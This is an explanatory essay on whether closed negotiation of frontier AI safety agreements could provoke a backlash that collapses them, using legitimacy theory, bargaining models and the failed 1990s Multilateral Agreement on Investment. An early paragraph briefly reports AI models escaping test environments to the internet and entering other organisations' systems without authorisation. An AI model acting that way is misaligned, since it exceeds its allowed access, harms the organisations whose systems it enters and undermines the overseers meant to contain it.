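# Could frontier AI safety agreements collapse under backlash against closed negotiation?

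## What closed negotiation is, and what it would mean for an AI agreement to collapse

Closed negotiation is bargaining in which outsiders cannot see the draft texts or take part before the negotiators settle the terms. Governments have long made treaties this way, mostly without much protest, but organised public opposition has defeated two far-reaching ones: the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which negotiators abandoned in 1998, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which the European Parliament voted down in 2012. AI companies and a few governments now settle safety terms for the most capable AI systems in similarly small groups. Six companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in November, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine companies and nine governments signed another text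 in Paris. Whether public anger could also bring down these agreements depends on what is closed about them and on what would count as failure for a document that often has no legal force.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies are partly defining this group themselves. Those three are planning an industry standards body. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李 noted that the definition of a frontier model was still vague and that the new body would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round.

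Frontier AI companies have reason to want common rules because of a run of accidents and because they compete with each other. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents of their own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Any of the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but rivalry has driven much of the progress, so the industry's proposals depend on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

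Competition law may treat an agreement among rival AI companies to hold back their products as collusion. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), an opinion piece, reported that the companies have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordination on safety. An antitrust waiver, which is government permission for competitors to coordinate in ways the law might otherwise forbid, would remove that obstacle, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his company need not wait for one. The companies therefore have a legal reason to want government officials in the negotiations, but no comparable legal reason to want anyone else there.

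### Four meanings of "closed"

A negotiation can be closed in four separate respects, and critics often run them together:

- Who is in the room. The circle may take in only governments, only companies, or also researchers, unions and consumer groups.
- Which texts the public can read. Negotiators may publish the final terms alone, or also their opening positions and the consolidated draft, which is the single working text of a negotiation, showing agreed and disputed wording.
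- When those texts appear. People who read a draft can still ask for changes, while people who read a signed text can only take it or leave it.
- Who must approve the result. Some agreements take effect only after an approval step, such as ratification by a parliament. Any body or person whose refusal is enough to stop an agreement is a veto point. Other agreements take effect as soon as the people in the room sign.

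The Dumfries House Principles were negotiated in private and then published. In September 2026 King Charles III convened leading figures from the AI sector at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that hosts conferences, then ran what its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) calls "confidential discussions", and published the resulting ten principles on 4 December. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Defenders who call the principles transparent and critics who call them a private deal are both right, because anyone can read the text, but outsiders had no part in the two months of talks that produced it and no parliament had to approve it.

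Publishing the final text does not seem to satisfy critics who care about the other three. President Trump published the White House accord the day it was signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Two weeks later Austin still objected that nothing in the episode reflected "a legislative choice, a transparent process, or a public vote". Two of those complaints, the lack of a legislative choice and of a public vote, concern approval, which publishing the text does not provide.

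### Where legitimacy comes from

The way an agreement is made affects its survival because it affects legitimacy, which is the belief among those affected that people entitled to make the agreement did so in an acceptable way. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) argues in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that legitimacy leads people to comply with policies that go against their own interests, even when they could easily escape the penalty. Without it, he argues, a government would either achieve little or have to run a police state.

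Scharpf adds that a policy needs more legitimacy when it threatens more important interests. This helps explain why, for decades, hardly anyone minded that the institutions of European integration looked so little like a national democracy. They mostly opened markets and harmonised product standards, on which governments broadly agreed. Complaints grew as security, employment and social policy came onto the European agenda. If Scharpf is right, closed negotiation that goes unnoticed on a dull subject can cause an uproar on one that people care about, so the long record of treaties negotiated in private without much protest is only weak reassurance for AI.

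According to Scharpf, the belief has two sources in modern democracies. Input legitimacy, or government "by the people", comes from institutions that respond to what the governed want, above all through elections. Output legitimacy, or government "for the people", comes from policies that solve common problems. An AI agreement would gain input legitimacy from a vote in an elected parliament, and output legitimacy if it reduced break-ins by AI models into other people's networks.

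In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt (2010) argues that this picture leaves out what happens between the demand and the result. Schmidt calls the missing part throughput legitimacy. It concerns the quality of the process: whether decision-makers answer for their decisions, whether citizens can get information, and whether organised groups outside government have access and influence. Schmidt's shorthand for this is governing "with" the people.

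Schmidt and Wood (2019) write in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that scholars often assume good results can offset a lack of participation, and that people forgive bad results if they approved the policy. Scharpf holds that no source of legitimacy fully replaces another. In Schmidt and Wood's account, a good process cannot make up for bad results or too little participation, but a bad process can cast doubt on both. Applied to AI, this would mean that secrecy can damage an agreement even if its terms are sensible, while openness will not rescue one whose terms are poor. The argument is about what ought to confer legitimacy and was developed for the European Union. Only data on ordinary people can show whether they react that way.

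Schmidt and Wood also warn that the virtues of a good process can conflict. For example, more transparency may reveal how few groups took part. Similarly, readers of the published list of signatories to the Dumfries House Principles can see which companies agreed to the terms and ask who else had a say.

An AI safety agreement struggles to earn legitimacy through results. Its best result is an accident that does not happen, which nobody can point to, and in its first months it has no results at all. Until it has some, its legitimacy has to rest on participation and process, where a closed negotiation is weakest. The agreement also has two separate audiences, a division that Scharpf's account of citizens and governments does not include. The parties that must comply are a handful of companies that took part in the negotiation. The people most likely to doubt the agreement's legitimacy were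 not involved and mostly have nothing to comply with, so their doubts can damage it only indirectly, through legislators, courts, customers or the companies' own staff.

### Four forms of collapse

An agreement can fail at several stages. Negotiators may abandon the talks before they have a text to sign, as they did with the investment agreement. A body with a veto may refuse approval, as the European Parliament did with the anti-counterfeiting agreement. Parties may withdraw after they have signed. Or all the parties may stay in but ignore the terms, so that the agreement formally exists but has no effect.

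That last form, neglect, is the hardest to observe because, unlike a vote or a withdrawal, it has no date. We can only infer it by comparing what the parties promised with what they did, which is impossible when the promises are vague. The companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could hire auditors on time and never complete an audit.

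Many agreements collapse without any backlash, meaning organised public opposition that makes it politically harder to approve or keep them. The companies behind the planned standards body first wanted one with federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 added that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. Officials and rival executives stopped that plan without any public involvement.

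A backlash may have little to do with secrecy. People who dislike what an agreement would do also have reason to attack how it was negotiated, because "they hid this from you" is an easier message to get across than an argument about a particular clause. To show that closed negotiation brought an agreement down, one has to show both that the closed process itself created or enlarged the opposition and that the opposition changed the decision of somebody with the power to end the agreement.

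### Four types of AI agreement

How an agreement can collapse depends on its type. The simplest type is a company pledge. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, ABC News reported. The Dumfries House Principles are a joint pledge by several companies.

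A self-regulatory body is an organisation that an industry sets up and funds to write and apply rules for its own members. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

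An accord between companies and one government brings a public authority into the negotiation but does not necessarily create any law. Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026) described it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as a formal version of industry self-regulation.

Agreements between states are the most ambitious type, and the main ones proposed for frontier AI have not yet been agreed. Amodei ranks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible of some of these proposals. A deal between the United States and its adversaries to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still.

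| Type | Example | Whose approval it needs | How it can fail once there is a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | Anthropic's access for evaluators | The company's own | Withdrawal, neglect |
| Self-regulatory body | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | The founding companies' | Withdrawal, neglect |
| Accord between companies and one government | White House accord | The signatories' | Withdrawal, neglect |
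| Agreement between states | A treaty on testing before release (proposed) | Governments', and often parliaments' | Refused approval, withdrawal, neglect |

The Paris Declaration fits more than one type of agreement because both heads of government and chief executives signed it. It has no ratification clause, so if it collapsed, it would do so more like an accord than a treaty.

Opponents of the two failed treaties could put pressure on governments that had not yet committed or a parliament that had not yet voted, but opponents of most current AI agreements have no such target. This protects the agreements from sudden defeat, but it also leaves them without the input legitimacy that a vote confers, and with little to stop a party from leaving. Scharpf describes the opposite danger for treaties, which is that more veto players make it harder to get anything done. European Union treaties,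 for example, need ratification by every national parliament, and in some countries a referendum too.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of bargaining explain why secrecy might help negotiators reach a deal but make them lose consent afterwards, though not how often either happens. Case histories can show the order of events and whether the people who defeated an agreement gave secrecy as their reason. But researchers study the investment and anti-counterfeiting agreements because they failed, so a reader who knows only those two will overestimate the danger. Comparing them with closed agreements that lasted, and with open ones that were attacked anyway, corrects some of this bias, although the cases differ in so many ways that the effect of secrecy is hard to isolate.

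Survey experiments isolate the effect of closed negotiation. Researchers describe the same agreement to randomly chosen groups, change only the account of how negotiators made it, and compare the levels of support. However, respondents are judging an imaginary agreement, usually for a few minutes. The current AI agreements have real texts and signatories, but they are only months old, so no one knows how they will end. Opinion polls measure what people think of AI and the companies that build it, but not whether they would spend evenings and weekends opposing an agreement, which a backlash requires.

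## Theory: what secrecy gains in bargaining and what it costs in consent

An international agreement has to satisfy both the other government and enough people at home to survive. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. Each leader negotiates at two tables at once, with foreign counterparts at one and party figures, government agencies and interest groups at the other. A sensible move at one table, such as raising energy prices, can be ruinous at the other. Putnam meant the scheme to fit any two organisations, including unions and employers, so a chief executive negotiating with a government also has a home table of directors, shareholders and staff.

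Putnam's central concept is the win-set, which is the set of all agreements that would get the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. A deal can last only if it lies in both sides' win-sets. Suppose two governments are negotiating how many weeks an AI company must wait between testing a model and releasing it. The first country's parliament would accept any wait of four weeks or more, and the second's would accept up to eight, so the governments can settle on anything from four to eight weeks. If a campaign in the second country then persuades its parliament to accept no more than five weeks, the range shrinks to between four and five. This helps the second government, because its negotiator can truthfully say that parliament will not accept more. But if the limit drops to three weeks, no deal is possible.

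If the limit falls to five weeks during the talks, the negotiators can adjust, but if it falls after they have signed a six-week deal, the second government cannot deliver what it promised. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from cheating by choice, and most collapses under backlash are of this kind. Putnam adds in a footnote that negotiators who knew the win-sets for certain would never propose an agreement that would lose. So a defeat at home usually means that somebody misjudged the home audience. That mistake is easier to make in closed talks, where negotiators hear mainly from the people they chose to consult.

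### The case for closed doors

Most agreements are packages. One side concedes on inspections to get what it wants on exports, and whoever loses by the first concession has good reason to attack it before anyone has secured the second. Private talks let negotiators complete the package before they disclose any of it. Spain's constitution-makers did this in 1978, according to the political theorist Jon Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*. They kept committee proceedings secret, barred the parties from submitting complete drafts, and traded concessions across the role of the Church, the autonomy of the provinces and economic policy. The resulting constitution had broad support, whereas a small majority had imposed the 1931 constitution on its opponents.

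Negotiators can also change their minds more easily in private. The delegates at the 1787 American constitutional convention in Philadelphia closed their debates partly for this reason. The French assembly of 1789 debated in public, and its radical members insisted on roll-call votes, which let them circulate lists in Paris of members who had opposed radical measures. Elster reports that many French delegates spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear, and that this fear was a major reason that proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto failed.

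Representatives may posture even without a mob watching, however. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?*, built a game-theoretic model of representatives who bargain for constituents unsure whether their representative shares their aims. When constituents can watch the talks, the easiest way for a representative to show loyalty is to refuse to compromise, even where a compromise would serve the constituents well. If both sides do this, the talks break down. Closed doors remove this reason to posture, but they also remove some of the constituents' power to hold the representative to account. Stasavage finds support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes about opening parliaments to the public and in the more recent dispute about opening the European Union's Council of Ministers.

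*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* reaches a similar result with a model in which principals (the people the negotiators represent) are unsure of their negotiators' skill instead of their loyalty. Some negotiators are poor at judging what the other side would accept. When their principals can see the whole process, these less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would in private, to look more skilled than they are.

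Elster thinks that secrecy raises the quality of the discussion that takes place but leaves less discussion and more bargaining, since nobody in a closed room needs to present a proposal as good for everyone. James Madison's notes from the Constitutional Convention contain both some very fine reasoning and some very hard bargains. The political theorist Simone Chambers (2004) similarly argues in *Behind Closed Doors* that private talk tends to serve narrow interests, while public talk tends to become shallow and crowd-pleasing.

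An audience may not shame people into arguing for the common good. In *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Naurin compared how business lobbyists argued in private and in public, and found little sign that publicity made their arguments more public-spirited. *Secret Government* (2021) goes further and argues that representatives in a legislature ought to deliberate behind closed doors.

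It is much less clear how many deals openness prevents. Scholars have written a great deal about the supposed trade-off between transparency and efficiency, but Coremans's *Opening up by Closing off* quotes a 2018 assessment that hardly anyone had tested it.

### The case against

People who can't watch their negotiator have no way to tell a good compromise from a betrayal. Suppose voters believe 80 of every 100 negotiators are faithful to them. A faithful negotiator makes a particular painful concession only if the other side will not agree without it, which happens half the time, while an unfaithful one always makes it. Then 40 faithful negotiators and 20 unfaithful ones make the concession, so voters who see only the result should lower their estimate that theirs is faithful from 80% to 67%. If they had initially trusted only half of all negotiators, the same concession would lower the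 estimate from 50% to 33%.

These numbers are also invented, but the mechanism is general. If voters had seen the other side refuse to budge, they would have had no reason to think less of a faithful negotiator. When talks are secret, voters can't tell honest negotiators from dishonest ones, so they judge the honest ones more harshly than they deserve, especially where trust was already low.

Secrecy also favours the negotiating parties over those left out. In disputes at the World Trade Organization, governments first try to settle in private consultations. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* accepts that states are more likely to settle behind closed doors but argues that privacy also lets them strike deals at the expense of other countries. If so, the higher settlement rate partly reflects deals that harm countries outside the talks.

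Agranov and Tergiman observed something similar in an experiment reported in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*. When participants had to compete for the favour of whoever held power, they used private channels to arrange backroom deals. When the experimenters made all communication public, the participants competed less and the outcomes were more equal. Unlike the losers in that experiment, consumer groups and unions take no part in most closed negotiations.

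Closed talks also delay objections until after the agreement is signed, when a parliament cannot amend it without reopening the talks. In Putnam's scheme, any amendment therefore counts as a rejection unless all the other parties accept it. As a result, some people who would have been content with a change to one clause oppose the whole agreement, probably most often where the negotiators failed to foresee the objection.

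### A break-even rule

If secrecy raises the chance of a deal but lowers the chance that the deal survives, its net effect depends on the product of the two probabilities. Nobody has measured them, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose closed talks reach a deal with probability 0.6 and open talks with probability 0.4, and that a deal survives public scrutiny with probability 0.5 if it came from closed talks and 0.8 if it came from open ones. The chance of a lasting agreement is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for closed talks and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for open ones.

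Secrecy pays only if 0.6 × 0.5 is larger than 0.4 × 0.8 or, after rearranging, if

chance of a deal (closed ÷ open) > chance of survival (open ÷ closed)

Secrecy helps only if it raises the chance of a deal by a larger factor than it lowers the chance that the deal survives. Here it raises the first by a factor of 1.5 and lowers the second by a factor of 1.6, so open talks are slightly better. If closed talks succeeded 65% of the time instead of 60%, secrecy would be better. Being confident about a particular case would require much better numbers than these.

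Under this rule, closed talks make the most sense for deals that would almost certainly fail in open ones. If open talks would succeed 70% of the time, closing them can multiply the chance of a deal by at most 1.43, because no probability can exceed 1. That is too little to offset dividing survival by 1.6.

Closed and open talks score almost the same but fail very differently. Out of 100 attempts, closed talks produce 30 agreements that collapse after announcement, and open talks produce eight. Open talks mostly fail before there is anything to announce. A public defeat presumably does more harm than a quiet failure, since it uses up goodwill and gives opponents practice. If the harm from each public defeat equals a tenth of the value of a lasting agreement, the score becomes 0.27 for closed talks and about 0.31 for open talks.

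The survival figures partly reflect selection. Some of the deals that open talks fail to reach would have been rejected by voters anyway, so holding a particular negotiation in the open might not raise the resulting deal's chance of survival by the full gap between 0.5 and 0.8.

### Private bargaining over published texts

Elster recommends that constitution-makers combine secret committees, to limit grandstanding, with public plenary debates, to limit horse-trading. Elster thinks there was too little publicity at Philadelphia and too much in Paris, and that Spain in 1978 may have come closest to the right balance. For an international agreement, the equivalent would be to publish the mandate (the negotiators' instructions on what they may seek) and each consolidated draft, while keeping the conversations private.

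This could beat both pure methods because the benefits of secrecy and the costs come largely from different things. Posturing comes from an audience for each remark and each vote, whereas late objections come from not seeing the text. A draft can show which wording is in dispute without showing who proposed it, so outsiders can object in time and negotiators can still retreat without embarrassment. Suppose that the mixture gives up a little of the chance of a deal and recovers much of the lost chance of survival:

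| Method | Chance of a deal | Chance that a deal survives | Lasting agreements per 100 attempts | Collapses after a deal per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.60 | 0.50 | 30 | 30 |
| Open | 0.40 | 0.80 | 32 | 8 |
| Private talks, published texts | 0.55 | 0.70 | 38.5 | 16.5 |

The numbers in the third row are invented, like those in the other two, and slightly more pessimistic guesses would reverse the result. With 0.45 and 0.60, the mixture would yield 27 lasting agreements, fewer than either alternative.

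Heldt (2019), in *Contested EU trade governance*, argues that partial disclosure can feed suspicion because it shows people that there is something they are still not seeing. Protest against the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a proposed trade agreement between the EU and the United States, continued to grow after the European Commission published many of its own negotiating texts. This does not prove Heldt's argument, since the campaign was gathering strength anyway. Heldt also argues that only full transparency, with both sides publishing all their negotiating texts, would calm protest, but the TTIP negotiators never tried it. Private talks would meet that definition if all the drafts were published.

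Publishing a mandate also shows it to the other side. A negotiator whose opponent can read the opening position may have to concede more, though Heldt notes that visible opposition at home can help a negotiator concede less, as it did for the government with the five-week limit. Officials who must publish documents may also write fewer of them, which Naurin, quoted by Coremans, calls "decision-making leakage". Coremans's own study of TTIP is more reassuring. Informal contacts between the Commission and the European Parliament increased along with transparency, but Coremans says that officials needed them to cope with the volume of new material and that they could help the Parliament understand what it had received.

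Immanuel Kant's publicity principle fits the mixture quite well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant considered an action affecting other people's rights wrong if its maxim, the rule behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The test applies to the rule, so particular acts can still be secret. Police who plan a raid on the mafia cannot announce the date, but they can openly defend a rule that such dates stay secret. Negotiators could likewise announce that conversations are private, that drafts are public and that parliament votes at the end. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that secrecy could sometimes make an act right, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. Negotiators who conceal even the existence of their talks are closer to Sidgwick. However, Kant had an ideally rational public in mind, so a real public may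 still object to a rule that passes his test.

### If nobody has to approve, or nobody notices

The arithmetic assumed that the public can defeat the agreement, but most current AI agreements have no approval step. Suppose that removing the vote raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.75 for closed deals and from 0.8 to 0.9 for open ones. Closed talks then produce 45 lasting agreements per 100 attempts, compared with 36 for open talks. A company or government that expects no vote therefore has good reason to negotiate in private.

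But an agreement can lose consent without a vote. Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home, formal or informal, that an agreement needs in order to work. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund that it will cut spending and the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has in effect failed. Putnam also cites the arms-for-hostages deal between the United States and Iran in the 1980s, which both governments seem to have wanted and which collapsed as soon as it became public. For an AI accord, the engineers who have to carry out the terms might hold an informal veto, as might a legislature that can pass a law to override them. Informal vetoes also make the word "survive" ambiguous, because an accord can stay in force for years while everyone ignores it.

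The public may never notice an agreement. Suppose that an unnoticed agreement survives with probability 0.9 however it was negotiated, and that a noticed one survives with the original probabilities of 0.5 after closed talks and 0.8 after open talks. Closed talks then produce more lasting agreements unless the chance of being noticed is above 90%. If that chance is 50%, they produce 42 lasting agreements per 100 attempts, compared with 34 for open talks. A negotiator who fully accepts that secrecy angers people might therefore still choose it, on the reasonable bet that few people will notice.

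That bet could go wrong. Secrecy may itself attract attention, since a leaked text makes a better news story than one that has been online for months. The odds also vary greatly with the subject.

### When technical agreements become mass issues

Political scientists use "politicisation" for the change from a specialist matter to a public dispute, which usually means that more people care about an issue and their opinions move further apart. *From Back Rooms to the Street?* (Meunier and Czesana, 2019) examines how much the public cares about European trade policy and finds that this concern comes in episodes rather than rising steadily. The European Union negotiated TTIP and agreements with Japan, Singapore and Vietnam in the same few years. TTIP drew hundreds of thousands of protesters, but few Europeans heard about the very large agreement with Japan, and hardly anyone tried to stop those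 with Singapore and Vietnam. Experts had long handled trade talks behind closed doors, so secrecy alone cannot explain why only some agreements caused an uproar.

Meunier and Czesana suggest six explanations, and are careful to say that they have not tested them:

- Newer agreements reach further into domestic rules on matters such as food safety and labour, which brings in groups that never cared about tariffs.
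- More people have become discontented with globalisation.
- The internet and social media have made it cheaper to organise.
- The European Parliament gained a veto over trade agreements in 2009, so campaigners had somebody to persuade.
- The United States, as a negotiating partner, provokes more interest than most.
- Foreign governments may have stirred up opposition.

Of the six, only the veto concerns how an agreement gets approved. Most of the others concern its content, the identity of the parties or the mood of the time. On this account, secrecy is more likely to intensify a backlash than to start one, much as Scharpf's point about dull subjects implies. AI safety agreements do not look dull, because they deal with products that more than a billion people use and with fears about jobs and survival.

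Putnam argues that an agreement becomes harder to ratify when a wider public gets involved. The people who follow an issue from the start are often those who would suffer without an agreement, such as exporters in a trade negotiation. Groups that join in once the issue is politicised tend to worry less about having no agreement, so they are more willing to vote no, and the win-set shrinks. This is one reason diplomats value secrecy.

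Publishing drafts may also make an agreement less likely to survive if it politicises a subject that would otherwise have stayed quiet. President Woodrow Wilson toured the United States in 1919 in the hope that a larger audience would save the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected it anyway. Openness helps an agreement survive only if the people it brings in early can get changes that satisfy them, or if they would have got involved later anyway.

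### What the evidence should look like if the theory is right

The argument has several consequences that case histories, experiments and polls can check.

- People who hear that negotiators made an agreement in secret should support it less than people who hear the same terms with an open process, and the gap should be widest among those who already distrust the negotiators. If there is no gap, secrecy's cost in consent is mostly imaginary.
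- Closed negotiations should fail late, after a text exists, while open ones should fail early or stall.
- Secrecy should do little harm on subjects that few people care about. Many closed agreements on such subjects should have lasted.
- Where a parliament or court holds a veto, opponents should concentrate on it. Where nobody does, an agreement that loses consent should decay through neglect or withdrawal, with no dramatic defeat.
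- Releasing a few documents in the middle of a dispute should calm people less than publishing the mandate and drafts from the beginning.
- Openly negotiated agreements should meet less opposition than closed ones on the same subjects. If they meet just as much, people probably dislike the terms themselves.

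## The Multilateral Agreement on Investment, 1995 to 1998

In May 1995, ministers of the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of rich market economies, gave their officials two years to write a treaty on foreign investment. Companies' investment in buying and building businesses abroad grew more than fourfold between 1986 and 1996, while world trade roughly doubled, according to *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (Henderson, 1999). Governments had signed hundreds of two-country investment treaties, and the ministers wanted one agreement with higher standards that other countries could join. The talks ended in December 1998 without a treaty. Henderson, a former head of the OECD's economics department, sympathised with the project, and a New Zealand business association published the study.

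Officials from the OECD's member countries, which eventually numbered 29, negotiated the agreement. Developing countries would be able to join later, on terms they had not helped to write. Talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO) would have included them, but in 1996 India, Egypt, Malaysia and Uganda were among those that resisted investment talks there. Eight non-members, including Argentina, Brazil and Chile, eventually attended the OECD talks as observers, the first from September 1997. Henderson sees nothing odd in joining a treaty that others wrote, since Mexico joined the world trade rules of 1947 some forty years later. But the arrangement let critics say that rich countries were writing rules for poor ones.

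### The terms

The central rule required a government to treat foreign investors at least as well as its own (national treatment) and at least as well as those of any other country (most-favoured-nation treatment). It applied to anything the government had not listed as an exception, and it covered entry into a country as well as treatment afterwards. A law that let officials screen foreign takeovers would therefore break the rule unless it was listed. Under a "ratchet" clause, a government that removed a restriction could not bring it back.

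A second rule required governments to pay compensation for expropriation, which means taking property. It also covered indirect expropriation, meaning measures with an equivalent effect. Nationalising a factory is plainly expropriation, but it is much less clear whether banning its only product would count.

Investor-state dispute settlement would have let investors enforce these rules themselves. Traditionally, an investor with a grievance abroad could sue in the local courts or ask its own government to take up the case. Under investor-state settlement, governments agree in the treaty to accept arbitration of future disputes. An investor who thinks a government has broken the treaty files a claim, and a small panel of arbitrators hears it and can order the government to pay damages. Panels normally cannot strike down a law, but the prospect of a large award can make a law expensive to keep.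 Domestic companies cannot use the system, and governments cannot start cases against investors under it.

According to *Lessons from the MAI* (1999), a study by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the objections to investor claims against governments came as a surprise because such claims were already a standard part of investment treaties. But OECD countries had signed almost none of those treaties with each other, so they mostly expected their companies to bring claims and rarely expected to face any themselves.

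Canada's parliament had banned imports of a fuel additive, and trade in it between provinces, on environmental and health grounds. Ethyl, the American company that made the additive, sued Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), arguing that the ban broke the agreement's rules on expropriation. Campaigners could now point to a company suing a rich democracy over an environmental law, under terms much like those in the OECD draft. Canada settled in July 1998, paying Ethyl and lifting the ban, so no panel ruled on whether the ban was expropriation.

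### From launch to breakdown

The talks were in trouble before most of the public had heard of them. In early 1997 the governments listed the exceptions they wanted. UNCTAD found that even otherwise liberal countries wanted so many that the treaty seemed unlikely to open markets further than existing OECD rules did. The negotiators missed their deadline of May 1997, and ministers gave them another year.

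By then a draft had probably leaked. The version campaigners published, Multinational Monitor's *Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (1997), is dated 13 January 1997. Campaigners say they had a draft online by April, but Henderson dates the leak to August. Jean-Claude Lefort, a French member of parliament who had campaigned against the agreement from early on, credits the newspaper *Le Monde diplomatique* with releasing a draft online in the autumn (*Les relations économiques entre l'Union européenne et les Etats-Unis*, 1998). These accounts may describe successive drafts posted at different times.

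A newspaper report on the website of Global Policy Forum, an advocacy group, traces the leak to the Canadian delegation, which feared that the agreement would expose Canadian culture to a flood of American imports. The delegation gave the text to the Council of Canadians, a nationalist campaign group, which passed it to the American consumer group Public Citizen. If this is right, the campaign got its most useful document because of a disagreement inside the negotiations.

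The text spread quickly by the standards of 1997. Kobrin, a business scholar writing in 1998, counted more than 600 organisations in nearly 70 countries that opposed the agreement. More than 50 other websites cited the website of the Preamble Collaborative, an American group. The coalition included environmentalists, unions, churches, consumer associations, local governments and groups representing indigenous peoples. OECD negotiators met more than 40 organisations in October 1997, but the organisations' representatives apparently left thinking that the negotiators had not listened.

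Parliaments took up the subject in early 1998. Parltrack's *OECD*, a record of European Parliament proceedings, shows that the Parliament adopted a critical resolution on 11 March. An Australian parliamentary committee advertised an inquiry in mid-March and had received 792 submissions when it issued its interim report in May. The overwhelming majority opposed the agreement or expressed concern about parts of it.

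France's position changed the most. In October 1997 a French delegate called the agreement reasonable. After protests in Paris in February 1998, many of them about the threat to French culture, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin's government set four conditions for signing. The agreement had to exempt culture, give no legitimacy to American laws that applied abroad, not interfere with European integration, and protect labour and environmental standards. In April OECD ministers suspended the talks for six months, and in May Jospin asked Catherine Lalumière, a French member of the European Parliament, to review the agreement.

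Jospin announced on 14 October that France would not return to the talks. Negotiators had hoped to have a text ready to sign in May 1999, but a British minister told the House of Commons on 27 October that this now seemed most unlikely, according to Hansard (1998), the official record. On 3 December the OECD confirmed that the negotiations were over.

### The Lalumière report

Lalumière and Jean-Pierre Landau, a senior finance official, consulted ministers, companies, unions and campaigners. In the Lalumière report, which Lefort reprinted, they concluded that people objected as much to how the agreement was being negotiated as to its content. Hardly anyone they met opposed foreign investment in principle. The main complaint was that the agreement put all the obligations on states and gave rights only to investors, and that foreign investors would have remedies that domestic ones lacked. Lalumière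 and Landau thought each part was technically defensible on its own, but the combination was "explosive".

They also found that ministers had never made the most important choices. Nobody had asked them to decide on the ratchet, investor claims, or the rule that everything unlisted was covered. Because officials had treated the talks as a technical exercise, the negotiation seemed secret to the public and the officials could not foresee trouble.

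Lalumière and Landau advised France not to resume the talks on the existing basis. They argued that adding clauses on labour and the environment would not be enough, because it would not address the complaint about sovereignty. Their report's seven conditions for a new agreement included ending investor claims, removing the ratchet and the wording on measures equivalent to expropriation, and requiring that enough emerging countries join. They said the new talks could take place at either the OECD or the WTO.

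Jospin chose the WTO as the forum for negotiations. Etienne (2015) argues in *Requiem pour l'AMI* that Lalumière's findings, read dispassionately, show that a deal was within reach. That seems optimistic, since the United States had joined the talks partly to get an effective system for settling disputes, and Lalumière's conditions would have stopped investors from using it.

### How secret were the talks?

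Henderson calls the charge of secrecy unfounded. The OECD held press conferences, opened a web page on the negotiations in June 1996, and published the committee report that proposed the talks, *A Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (1995). But it kept the working drafts and the records of meetings confidential. The public copy of one negotiating paper, the OECD's *Results of the Informal Consultations on Special Topics* (1997), is dated January 2000, more than a year after the talks had ended. So the critics are right that the OECD hid the text, although Henderson is right that it did not hide the negotiation. Henderson also accepts that wider consultation from the start would have helped protect the OECD from the charge.

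Many politicians knew as little as the public did. One French deputy, Pierre Carassus, had to submit a written question in the Assemblée nationale to find out who was negotiating for France. The journalist Paul Vallely reported that Jack Straw, a leading British politician, admitted on television that he did not know what the agreement was. Lalumière and Landau found that French members of parliament learned what was at stake from campaigners, unions and the press. As a result, few politicians were ready to defend the agreement when the attacks began.

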